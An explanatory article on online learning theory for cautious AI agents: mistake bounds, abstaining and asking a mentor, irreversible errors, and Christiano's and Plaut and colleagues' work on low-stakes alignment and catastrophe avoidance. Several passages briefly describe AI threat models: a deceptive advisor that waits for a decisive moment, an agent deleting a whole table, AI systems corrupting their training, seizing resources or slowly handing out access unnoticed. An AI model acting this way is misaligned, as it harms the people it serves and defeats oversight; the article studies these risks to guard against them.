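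The model came out of research on agents that have to explore. In another example from the paper, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes. The cost of each stretch of road depends on which of three features it has, and the agent doesn't know what each feature costs. After taking the middle route, it knows that a stretch with all three features costs 3 and a stretch with only the first costs 1, so a stretch with the second and third must cost 2. But it can't work out the cost of the third alone. Guessing that each feature costs 1 fits everything it has seen and makes the middle route look cheapest. An agent that guesses this will keep taking the middle route, which costs 13, and never discover that the top route costs 12. An agent that keeps track of which costs it can derive will try the top route next. It takes a needlessly expensive route at most three times, once per feature.

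An agent needs more observations to learn when outcomes are random. Suppose it has to estimate the chance that a supplier delivers on time and sees only whether each delivery was late. The method in the paper needs 1,060 deliveries to estimate that chance to within five percentage points with 99% confidence.

If a learner never errs when it answers and asks for help at most B times, it would make at most B mistakes by guessing instead of asking. So B can't be smaller than the pool's Littlestone dimension, and as the checklist shows, it may have to be far larger.

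Twenty years earlier, in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), Rivest and Sloan described a learner that writes a program which answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called the learner reliable if its program is never wrong. A program that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, so they also required that, with high probability, the program gives that answer in only a small share of cases.

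Rivest and Sloan use the example of the rule for who counts as a dependent on a US tax return. A teacher breaks the rule into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples, and it uses the result only when all of them agree. It may never learn how to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents are all dead, but it will answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Such cases seldom come up because Rivest and Sloan draw their examples at random from a fixed source, but in the KWIK model an adversary can choose to ask only about such cases.

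### Allowing a few mistakes

Most of the queries go toward preventing the last mistake or two. Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner that may make m mistakes needs at most

(m + 1) · N^(1/(m+1))

queries. With 1,024 experts, this gives 64 queries for one mistake and 20 for four.

If the agent may make one mistake, it starts with a threshold of 32, the square root of 1,024. It follows the majority when fewer than 32 survivors are in the minority, and asks otherwise. Each query removes at least 32 experts, so the agent makes at most 32 queries before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 survivors, and the agent then switches to the unanimity rule, which needs at most 30 more queries.

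With four mistakes allowed, the agent starts with a threshold of 256. The first mistake leaves at most 256 surviving experts, and the agent lowers the threshold to 64. It lowers the threshold to 16 after the second mistake and to 4 after the third, then requires unanimity after the fourth. Each of these five stages needs at most four queries, so the agent makes at most 20 in total.

The agent therefore guesses only when the vote is lopsided, because if the majority is then wrong, the agent removes most of the experts from its list. A lopsided vote doesn't make the majority more likely to be right, since an adversary picks the outcomes. Some agents that vote over models of their mentor also use a safety margin, though for a different purpose.

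### Two eggs and a tall building

Sayedi and colleagues relate their method to a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs and a building with 100 floors, and you want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you would have to try every floor in order from the bottom. With two, you can drop the first from floor 14. If it breaks, you test floors 1 to 13 in order with the second egg, for at most 14 drops. If it survives, you go up 13 floors to floor 27, then 12 floors to floor 39, and so on. Each step is one floor shorter because you have used one more drop. Fourteen drops are always enough, since 14 + 13 + … + 1 is 105, which is more than the 100 floors.

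In the egg-drop puzzle, the floors correspond to experts and a broken egg to a mistake. The floors skipped in one step are the minority. If the egg survives, you can rule those floors out, as a query can rule out the minority. If it breaks, only those floors remain, as only the minority remains after a mistake. An agent allowed m mistakes has m + 1 eggs, because with the last egg it has to go floor by floor, as the unanimity rule does.

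If the agent lowers its threshold a little after every query, just as the steps in the building puzzle get shorter, the query limit for one mistake falls from 64 to about 45.

Like halving, these methods have to count the votes of the whole pool, which is infeasible for a billion rules. For the checklist, Sayedi and colleagues have a fast method. The agent sorts the conditions into those that matter, those that don't and those it hasn't settled. It already knows the answer if a payment fails a condition that matters, or fails only conditions that don't. For other payments it acts as follows:

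- If the payment fails exactly one unsettled condition, the agent asks. The mentor's answer settles that condition.
- If it fails two or more, the agent says "unsafe". If this is wrong, none of those conditions matters, so the mistake settles at least two.

With 30 conditions, the agent therefore makes at most 15 mistakes, and its mistakes and queries together never exceed 30. If a query does less harm than a mistake, the agent's worst case is better than that of an agent that never asks, which can make 30 mistakes. All the mistakes are refusals of safe payments.

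### The exact trade-off for each pool

As with halving, a bound that depends only on N can be far too pessimistic for a particular pool. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best guarantee for every pool when a deterministic learner must make at most m mistakes. This guarantee is the pool's extended Littlestone dimension, the largest number of rounds ending in a mistake or a query that an adversary can force on any such learner.

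The adversary's plan is again a mistake tree, but each question is now also marked with the branch the adversary takes if the learner asks for help.

The best learner compares three numbers whenever the survivors disagree and it has mistakes left:

- If it says "yes" and is wrong, how many more mistakes and queries could follow, with one fewer mistake allowed?
- If it says "no" and is wrong, how many could follow?
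- If it asks, how many could follow under the worse of the two outcomes, with all its remaining mistakes still available?

It picks the option with the smallest number. Once it has no mistakes left, it follows the unanimity rule.

For any pool of N experts, the number t of mistakes and queries together satisfies

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, m + 1) ≤ N,

where C(t, i) again counts the ways to choose i things out of t. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that spending limits reach this bound exactly. With 1,024 of them, the numbers are as follows.

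| Mistakes allowed | Limit on queries from the simple methods | Mistakes plus queries, best method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |

An agent that never asks for help can make up to ten mistakes in this pool. Lowering that limit to four raises the maximum total of mistakes and requests for help only from ten to 11. Lowering it to one raises the total to 44, and allowing none raises it to 1,023. An office could reasonably set the limit at four by default and require unanimity only where the stakes are high.

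In other pools, the trade-off between mistakes and requests for help is abrupt. If there are infinitely many customer accounts, each with an advisor who suspects it, an agent that must never err may have to ask forever, while an agent allowed one mistake doesn't need to ask at all.

### When no expert is perfect

Without a perfect expert, all the survivors can agree and still be wrong, and the unanimity rule then gives the wrong answer without asking.

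Suppose the best expert may be wrong on up to k questions. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that an agent that guarantees fewer than k mistakes may have to ask for help without limit, even if the pool contains only one expert. The adversary makes the expert wrong whenever the agent follows it and right whenever the agent asks. Once the agent has made as many mistakes as its guarantee allows, the expert can still be wrong once more. The agent has to keep asking because it can never rule out that the expert will be wrong on the next question.

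Suppose there are N experts, the best of whom makes at most k mistakes, and the agent is allowed m mistakes, where m is at least k. The agent's mistakes and queries then total at most e(m + 1) · N^(1/(m+1−k)), where e is about 2.718. With 1,024 experts and k = 1, the total is at most 260 if the agent is allowed two mistakes and at most 65 if it is allowed five.

The experts can also be allowed to say "ask". In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) compare the agent with the expert who asks least often among those who never give a wrong answer. Such an expert always exists if the pool includes one who asks about everything, so assuming a perfect expert is no longer a strong assumption. But if the expert who always asks is the only one who never errs, the agent may ask nearly every day.

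Gangrade and colleagues study an agent that sees the outcome only when it asks. It removes experts who turn out to be wrong and copies the survivors when they agree. When they disagree, it asks with a small probability p and otherwise gives an answer that some survivor supports. A faulty expert misleads the agent about 1/p times on average before a query exposes the expert. With eight experts, 10,000 days and p = 3%, the agent expects at most 300 more queries than the best error-free expert and about 230 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, over T days and for any μ between 0 and 1, the agent can keep its mistakes to roughly T^μ and its extra queries to roughly T^(1 − μ). No method achieves a better combination as T grows.

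### Ordinary questions mixed with traps

When the pool has an advisor for every possible spending limit, including fractions of a cent, an agent learns easily from random payments. Asking doesn't help it against an adversary who picks every payment, because with any fixed limit on its mistakes, the agent may have to ask forever.

In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a setting between these two. Each day's payment is either ordinary, meaning drawn at random from a fixed source, or injected by an adversary. Nobody tells the agent which. Mistakes count every day, but queries count only on ordinary days. The agent sees the outcome in either case.

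In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) motivate this with computers that guess which way a program will branch so they can start work early. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting only gives up a head start. Losing the head start matters for ordinary programs but not for malicious ones. The free queries are harder to justify when a person has to answer them, because an attacker could fill the head of operations' whole day with borderline payments without adding to the agent's count.

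Their November 2026 paper still assumes a perfect expert. In the simplest case, the agent knows the source of ordinary payments. For spending limits, let p be the chance that the surviving limits disagree about a random ordinary payment. The agent tracks 1 + βp, where β is a large constant. When the surviving limits disagree about a payment, the agent calculates what this number would be after each outcome. If both results are above three quarters of the current value, it asks. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger result.

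The proof of the mistake bound is much like the one for halving. A mistake leaves the agent with the smaller result, so the number falls by at least a quarter. It starts at no more than 1 + β and never drops below 1. Hence

M ≤ ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The agent also rarely asks about ordinary payments. A payment divides the disputed range into two parts, and each outcome leaves one of them in dispute. Both resulting values can exceed three quarters of the current value only if p is below 1/β, and an ordinary payment falls in a range that small with probability less than 1/β. Over 10,000 days with β = 10,000, the agent makes at most 32 mistakes and asks about at most one ordinary payment on average. For a pool of VC dimension d, Blanchard and colleagues multiply the mistake bound by d and prove a limit of two such queries.

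If the agent doesn't know the source, both numbers grow much faster. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee for every pool of finite VC dimension d, with both numbers growing roughly as T^(3/4) when balanced. Blanchard and colleagues lower the sum of the two to order √(dT), provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. More generally, an agent can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its queries on ordinary days to order d · T^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1.

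The method replaces p with a count of the groups of past questions whose outcomes the experts could still have explained if those outcomes had been different. This count can rise a little every day, so the mistake limit now grows with T. To bound the queries, the proof considers the ordinary questions in a different order. Only a limited number of them would make the agent ask if they came last. Since they arrive in random order, today's ordinary question is unlikely to be one of those few. For spending limits over 10,000 days, a simple version of the method allows up to 334 mistakes and about 1,000 queries on ordinary days.

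*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows, using a pool of VC dimension 1, that no method can get below order √T in general. Suppose 10,000 days are divided into 100 blocks. In each block, the agent faces 100 possible questions, one of which has a different answer from the rest. The questions in one block come from the ordinary source and the adversary has injected all the others, but the agent can't tell which block is the ordinary one. If the agent answers a new question, it has roughly a 1% chance of being wrong. If it asks, there is a 1% chance that the query counts as an error. Either way, it averages about 0.01 errors per day, which adds up to on the order of 100, or √T, over the 10,000 days.

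### Traps without a perfect expert

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, November 2026) drops the assumption that one expert is perfect and lets the adversary choose every outcome. The method groups similar experts into "brackets". Suppose past payments include $4,000 and $4,010 but nothing in between. One bracket predicts "safe" up to $4,000 and "unsafe" from $4,010, and any payment in between triggers a request for help. This bracket represents all the spending limits in that gap. Whenever it makes a prediction, it agrees with each of them, so it never makes more mistakes than any of them.

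This turns an infinite pool into at most one bracket per gap between past payments, few enough for multiplicative weights. The agent picks a bracket at random according to the weights and lowers a bracket's weight when it answers wrongly, but not when it asks for help.

With these brackets, the agent rarely asks about ordinary payments, because no earlier ordinary payment fell inside the gap. The agent doesn't have to work out which past payments were traps, because an injected payment can only split a gap into smaller ones. The agent asks throughout an opening block of days and builds new brackets from the whole history at the start of each later block. Longer blocks mean more queries but fewer mistakes, since the weights reset in every block.

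When queries on ordinary days are balanced against mistakes beyond those of the best expert, both grow roughly as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of days. Montasser proves this for an adversary who reacts to the agent, and for pools of experts that include linear rules and some neural networks. For spending limits over 10,000 days, the bound is about 1,000 more mistakes than the best limit makes.

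That is a bound on regret, so if the best spending limit is wrong on 500 of those days, the agent could make up to about 1,500 mistakes. The queries don't protect it from the best expert's errors, because a bracket triggers a query only when the spending limits it represents might disagree. If those limits all classify a bad payment as safe, the bracket does too.

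## Why few mistakes can still include an irreversible one

With 1,024 advisors, one of them perfect, a halving agent makes at most ten mistakes, however long it runs. The bound limits only the number of mistakes, so one of the ten could still be deleting the only copy of an office's customer records.

### Ten mistakes of unequal size

Suppose each mistake has probability q, independently of the others, of being fatal, meaning the office can't recover from it. The chance of surviving M mistakes is then (1 − q)ᴹ. The table applies this formula to the largest number of mistakes halving can make with three pools.

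| Chance that a mistake is fatal | 8 advisors, 3 mistakes | 1,024 advisors, 10 mistakes | A million advisors, 19 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 14% |

Doubling the pool adds one mistake to the bound, so it multiplies the guaranteed chance of survival by 1 − q, where q is the chance that a mistake is irreversible. The reduction is small when q is 0.1% but large when q is 10%. Plaut and colleagues base their 2024 model on a similar product, which multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round.

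An office can push the agent's mistakes toward the harmless kind. Suppose wrong refusals only cause delays, and the agent approves an action only if at most 1/32 of the surviving advisors object. A wrong approval then leaves only the objectors on the list, so with 1,024 advisors the agent approves at most two unsafe actions. But it may refuse up to 126 safe ones, because a wrong refusal may remove little more than 1/32 of the list, and only one advisor once fewer than 32 are left. If the agent approves only when nobody objects, it never approves an unsafe action but may wrongly refuse 1,023 times. Both limits on wrong refusals require the agent to find out when a refusal was wrong. This approach also fails when refusing can do permanent harm, such as refusing to pay an insurance premium on the last day before the policy lapses.

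Damage can be unlimited even when the number of mistakes hardly grows. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) proves this for a simple control problem in which a controller has to keep a reading near zero. At every step, the system multiplies the reading by a fixed number that the controller doesn't know, and an adversary pushes the result up or down by at most 1. A step counts as a mistake if the reading is further from zero than a limit slightly above 1.

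Ho takes a good controller and adds deliberate kicks, each larger than the last. If they come at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, only four fall within the first million steps. Each kick after the first adds at most three mistakes. But the kicks grow without limit, so the reading eventually exceeds whatever level would break the equipment.

The safest controller can also have high regret, the usual measure, so someone choosing controllers by regret would reject it. Ho finds the controller with the smallest possible worst reading, which is 2 if the unknown multiplier lies between −1 and 1. In one case, the reading under this controller stays at 0.5 forever, because a deviation that small reveals nothing about the multiplier. If the cost is the sum of the readings' distances from zero, the controller's regret is about 500 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing.

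### The adversary picks the day

The survival table assumes that each mistake has the same chance of being fatal, but an adversary can time the mistakes for the days when they do the most damage.

An irreversible mistake is possible even with only two advisors. Suppose they agree for 999 days and split on the thousandth, when someone proposes deleting the backups. Their records are identical, so past performance cannot show which one to trust. An adversary can make any deterministic agent wrong that day, and an agent that tosses a coin is wrong half the time. The mistake bound for two advisors is one, so an agent can stay within it and still get this decision wrong.

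In a large pool, a single liar can't change the majority vote. But ordinary errors remove other advisors over the years, even on days when the agent is right. A liar who tells the truth all that time may become one of the last two advisors, and its vote is then enough to produce a tie.

A learner can also have a good total while failing at everything important. In *Online Guarantees and AI Control*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a predictor that does at least as well overall as any human and is very good at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each success there can offset a completely wrong answer to an important question.

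For example, suppose the best human makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 trivial questions and none on ten proposed deletions. The predictor makes 190 mistakes on the trivial questions and gets all ten deletions wrong. Both make 200 mistakes, so the predictor's regret is zero.

Christiano considers this "a very unnatural behavior" and suggests a stricter comparison, with everything a human could do while consulting the predictor. A person who used the predictor for trivia but decided about deletions without it would make 190 mistakes, so the predictor's regret would be ten. The stricter comparison reveals the problem but doesn't rule it out, because with 1,024 strategies to compare, the regret bound for multiplicative weights allows about 59 extra mistakes over that many rounds. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying. When one expert is perfect, the learner can't make up for mistakes on some decisions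 by outperforming that expert on others, but all log₂ N mistakes the bound allows can still fall on the decisions that matter.

### Heaven or Hell

A mistake bound limits how many wrong answers the agent gives to the questions it actually faces, and the agent's own decisions can determine what those questions are.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, whatever the agent does afterward. The agent can't tell in advance which is which.

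Now suppose the agent has two advisors, one of them perfect, who recommend different actions. If it follows the wrong one, it makes one mistake and enters Hell. All actions there are equally bad, so the agent can't do worse than the perfect advisor would in its place, and it makes no more mistakes. Its total is one, which equals the bound of log₂ 2.

Suppose each round in Heaven is worth 1 and each round in Hell 0, and a mentor starts from the same position but chooses Heaven. After 1,000 rounds, the first of which is worth the same either way, the mentor is 999 ahead. Plaut and colleagues divide such a gap into two parts:

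- **Action-based regret** measures how much better the mentor's actions would have been in the situations the agent reached. Here it is zero.
- **State-based regret** measures how much worse those situations were than the ones the mentor reached. Here it is 999.

Ordinary regret in online learning includes only the first part. The second part can be large in an office too. If an agent approves the deletion of the customer database, every later question may be about which creditor to pay first, and a perfect advisor can answer all of these correctly without saving the business.

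No learner can avoid irreversible mistakes in general. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) prove this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, using an adversary that works out which of two actions the learner is more likely to choose in the first round. If the learner chooses that action, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it chooses the other, it loses nothing.

The learner's ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because both actions incur the same loss in any given round. Yet its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more, and it would have lost nothing by always playing the other action. Arora and colleagues call the comparison with that alternative "policy regret", because it accounts for how the adversary would have responded to a different policy. They point out that a learner can even lower its ordinary regret by provoking punishment that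 makes every alternative equally bad.

Policy regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the adversary remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. To achieve this, the learner repeats each action for a block of rounds much longer than that memory and judges the action by its average result. But if the adversary's memory is short, the effects of any mistake eventually end, so this assumption excludes irreversible errors. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that the opponent adapts only to the learner's last few policies.

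### Living to use the lesson

Each mistake in the halving proof eliminates at least half of the remaining advisors. This helps the agent only if it can keep working afterward. If the agent starts with 1,024 advisors and its first mistake is fatal, it rules out at least 512 of them but has no later decisions in which to use that information.

The prospects are worse for agents that learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results, and its theory often assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and studies agents whose results are certain to approach the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. "Best possible" means the best the agent can still achieve from its current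 situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal.

Such an agent has to keep exploring, because an option it has neglected might be better. Cohen and colleagues prove that it will therefore, with probability 1, either cause any given event or permanently lose any recognizable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for an advanced agent that can't destroy itself and so has lost much of its ordinary freedom. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. The strongest version of the theorem assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

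The theorem doesn't apply to halving, because the halving agent never has to experiment. It sees every advisor's answer and learns which answer was right, so it can discard an advisor without having followed its advice. It also starts with far more knowledge than the agents in the theorem, because it knows that at least one of its advisors is perfect.

Ho's control problem shows why a deliberate test can do more harm than good even when the learner survives it. The system magnifies the test's effect one step before the controller can use what the test reveals. The best controller therefore never runs tests and learns only from disturbances that happen anyway.

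Extreme caution can prevent learning too. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a starting probability to every environment a computer could simulate. They choose these probabilities so that AIXI believes any departure from a particular policy will very probably lead to "hell", where reward is zero forever. AIXI then follows that policy unless it expects the policy to bring almost no reward. While it does, it gets no evidence that its belief about hell is wrong.

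Some harm is serious enough to teach an agent something without destroying it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving a bad case of food poisoning. They suggest that agents without a mentor might learn caution this way, but their model doesn't cover it.

### When a count of mistakes is enough

If no mistake can cost more than C, the total loss is at most C · log₂ N, where N is the number of advisors. If a wrong decision about an ordinary payment costs at most $200, an office with 1,024 advisors loses at most $2,000 over the agent's working life, and doubling the pool adds at most $200. If a mistake can cost $5 million, the bound rises to $50 million, which is too high to protect an office worth $5 million.

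C has to include everything that follows from a mistake. Sending a password to the wrong person may do no harm that day but allow a theft a month later.

In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI systems that people keep retraining. Christiano calls the stakes low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself, and what matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people.

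Under these conditions, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. If the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses become large.

To account for Hell, the formal version redefines the value of an answer as everything we can expect to follow from it, provided the system is aligned (does what people intend) from then on. Each bad answer lowers that value, and the drops add up to the gap between what happened and what a system aligned from the start would have achieved. Entering Hell therefore counts as one enormous drop.

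Let ρ be the largest possible drop from one decision, and D the number of rounds before the developers can retrain the system on its result. Christiano's goal is a total loss on the order of

ρ · D · √T.

For example, if a decision can cost at most $100 and retraining takes a week, the formula gives $70,000 over 10,000 days, or $7 a day, up to a constant factor. Over a million days, it gives 70 cents a day. If a single decision can destroy a $5 million business, ρD alone is $35 million, so the bound is useless.

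Standard training methods provably achieve the √T rate when the loss function is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the target is fixed. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so Christiano argues only informally that they should behave similarly. The argument also assumes that the training signal measures the value of each decision correctly. Christiano expects getting this signal right to be the main difficulty, and he treats low-stakes alignment as a separate problem so that researchers can concentrate on it.

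A low-stakes situation can still be harmful. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still make things steadily worse if people didn't understand each step. In the office, the agent might give away one small access right each day, and nobody would object until an outsider could open every account.

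### Making the mistakes in rehearsal

The agent can also make its mistakes where they do no harm. *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), also by Christiano, includes a version of the problem with a training phase in which catastrophes carry no penalty. The office agent could practice on old payments and deletions whose correct answers are on file.

The agent doesn't know when it has made its last mistake, but if the practice cases are random, it can tell when further mistakes have become rare. Marmolejo, in *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm*, gives a method for any learner with a mistake bound M:

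1. The learner works through independent random cases and changes its rule only after a mistake.
2. It stops when the same rule has survived (1/ε) · ln(M/δ) cases in a row.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule is wrong on at most a share ε of cases from the same source. To prove this, take any rule with a higher error rate. It survives that many cases with probability below

(1 − ε)^((1/ε) ln(M/δ)) ≤ e^(−ln(M/δ)) = δ/M.

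The learner uses at most M faulty rules, because after M mistakes its rule must be correct. The chance that a faulty rule survives is therefore below δ.

With M = 10, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a rule must get about 6,900 cases in a row right. The rehearsal takes at most about 69,000 cases, because the agent may have to restart the count after each mistake. For a finite pool, it can be simpler to test all the advisors at once. After about 11,500 random cases, every advisor still on the list from a pool of 1,024 has an error rate of at most 0.1%, with 99% confidence. Marmolejo's method also works for infinite pools that have a mistake bound.

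At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in its next 1,000 decisions. For a 99% chance of no mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the error rate ε has to be about one in a million, and a rule then has to get 6.9 million practice cases right. Increasing confidence adds far fewer cases. With ε at 0.1%, reducing δ from 1% to one in a million only raises the number of cases from 6,900 to about 16,100.

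All these figures are based on the assumption that the real cases come from the same source as the practice cases. Christiano describes such guarantees as "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because conditions usually change after training. For example, a fraudster might study the old payments and send one unlike any of them.

The developers could search for cases that the agent gets wrong instead of drawing cases at random. If they could search every possible situation, a halving agent with 1,024 advisors would fail at most ten times during the search. Once they found no more failures, the agent would be right in every situation. Christiano proposes a search of this kind before every real use, but this is difficult because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. A second AI system could look for failures more selectively, though Christiano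 doesn't think this would be enough on its own.

### Majority for small decisions, unanimity for large ones

An agent with a mentor can make its mistakes on cheap decisions and ask for help with expensive ones. It keeps a single list of survivors and treats the two kinds of round differently:

- If the stakes are low, it follows the majority.
- If the stakes are high, it acts only when all the survivors agree, and otherwise asks the mentor.

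In both cases, it removes every advisor who turns out to be wrong.

If the pool contains a perfect advisor and the mentor's answers are correct, this agent never makes a high-stakes mistake, for the same reason as under the unanimity rule. As before, it makes at most log₂ N low-stakes mistakes and at most N − 1 queries. If each low-stakes mistake does at most C harm, the total harm from mistakes is again at most C · log₂ N, even though the agent now also makes decisions that could ruin the office.

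The agent can't reach both limits in the same run. Going backward from the end, when at least one advisor is left, undoing a mistake at least doubles the list and undoing a query adds at least one advisor. A run with M mistakes therefore satisfies

2ᴹ + number of queries ≤ N.

With 1,024 advisors, an agent that makes five minor mistakes asks at most 992 times, and one that makes nine asks at most 512 times.

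The rule depends on recognizing high stakes in advance. To be cautious, the agent can treat a round as high-stakes whenever any surviving advisor does. False alarms don't raise the limit of N − 1 queries, because the agent still asks only when the survivors disagree about the answer, and each reply from the mentor removes at least one survivor. Besides giving the right answer, the perfect advisor only has to recognize high stakes when they arise.

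That may be a difficult requirement to meet. In the earlier request to "get rid of" one record, most advisors would have seen a minor cleanup, but the agent deleted the whole table. Christiano warns that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. The judge should therefore be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges.

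The mentor also has to be right, because one wrong answer from it removes the perfect advisor, and the remaining advisors may then unanimously approve a disastrous action.

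## An agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations

The unanimity rule prevents every mistake, but when infinitely many rules are possible, the agent may have to ask for help forever. A 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues instead allows some mistakes but keeps each one nearly harmless. The agent asks its mentor whenever a situation is too different from those the mentor has already dealt with. Otherwise it relies on an ordinary learning algorithm. The total risk is then at most the number of mistakes times the largest risk from any one of them.

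### Surviving every round

Each round begins with an input, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. For a payment, these might include the amount and the age of the customer's account. The agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, and if it asks, it does what the mentor would do.

The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, assuming that no catastrophe has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T rounds gives the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. If the payoff is 0.9999 in every round, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is only 37%. Most regret bounds would guarantee that the average risk per round approaches zero, but the total risk over all rounds has to approach zero too.

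Regret compares the agent with the mentor:

regret = ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(agent's chance of survival).

At a regret of 0.1, the agent's chance of survival is about 90% of the mentor's.

The agent never sees a payoff, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it gets no feedback when it acts alone.

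A mistake here is any departure from what the mentor would have done. The mentor follows a fixed rule, and the agent knows a class of rules that includes the mentor's. Each rule in the class is an expert, and "perfect" now means only that an expert always agrees with the mentor. The mentor's own rule is therefore a perfect expert even if the mentor makes terrible decisions, so the assumption of a perfect expert is much easier to satisfy than before.

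### A flawless mentor isn't enough

Without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues prove this using random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs.

Suppose the numbers are payment amounts, as fractions of the largest possible payment. The adversary divides the range into 100,000 bands and tosses a coin for each band to decide whether approving or refusing is the safe action there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the band. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the band's edges, but dips in the middle by half the band's width, or five in a million. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one band to the next without a jump in risk.

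With a million rounds and 10,000 queries, the agent knows the safe action in at most 10,000 bands, because an answer about one band doesn't help with any other. It has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average of 2.5 in a million to the regret, for a total of about 1.1. The mentor is certain to survive, but the agent has about a one-in-three chance.

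In a longer run, the agent asks the mentor in a smaller fraction of rounds but is also less likely to survive. With a trillion rounds, 100 million queries and ten billion bands, it asks in one round out of 10,000 instead of one out of 100, and its chance of survival is about four in a million.

In general, if the agent makes Q queries in T rounds, the adversary uses about √(QT) bands. The adversary needs many more bands than queries so that most bands stay unexplored. But narrower bands have shallower dips, and with T bands the total regret from this construction would stay constant as T grew. With √(QT) bands, the regret grows at least in proportion to √(T/Q), so it is unbounded unless the agent keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds.

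The mentor's rule in this example is as complicated as 100,000 coin tosses, and it gets more complicated as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the class of possible rules have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with "smooth" inputs. Inputs are smooth if the adversary picks only the probabilities of the next input and can't make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be in a uniform draw. With σ = 0.01, for example, the adversary can make a range of payments up to 100 times as likely as usual, but it can't pick an exact amount. These are standard conditions for learning when no mistake is catastrophic.

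### Learning from similar cases

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, then

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. In other words, doing what the mentor did in a similar case is at most slightly riskier than doing what the mentor would do now. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe too.

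The result fails without this assumption, even for very simple rules. Suppose the mentor approves payments in only one of the 100,000 bands and refuses all others, and any departure from the mentor's rule is fatal. The rule consists of a lower and an upper limit, so its class has a VC dimension of 2. With 10,000 queries, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never asking about the approved band. About ten of the million payments fall in that band, and the agent has no way to recognize them. If it refuses every payment in the bands it hasn't asked about, it gets those ten wrong. If it approves a payment in one of those bands, the band is almost certainly the wrong one. So its chance of survival is at most about 10%, and this chance falls toward zero in longer runs with proportionally fewer queries.

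The local generalization assumption rules out this case because two payments on either side of a band's edge are nearly identical, yet copying the decision from one to the other would be fatal. It is a strong assumption about irreversible errors because it rules out any situation where a small change makes a safe action fatal.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how we describe the situation. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that includes only the size of the spot, but it could hold for one that places spots on either side of 3 mm far apart. The agent only needs to measure how far the current case is from the nearest relevant case in its records, and it can do this without knowing the description or the value of L.

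### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent first chooses a distance r within which it considers two cases similar. If the class of rules is infinite, the agent also replaces it with a finite list of rules that closely approximates it. Each round then goes as follows.

1. With a small probability p, the agent makes a spot check by asking the mentor, and uses the answer to update the weights of the rules on its list.
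2. Otherwise, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights, as in Hedge, and looks up what that rule would do.
3. It searches its records for earlier cases in which the mentor took this same action. If none is within distance r, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and adds the case to its records.
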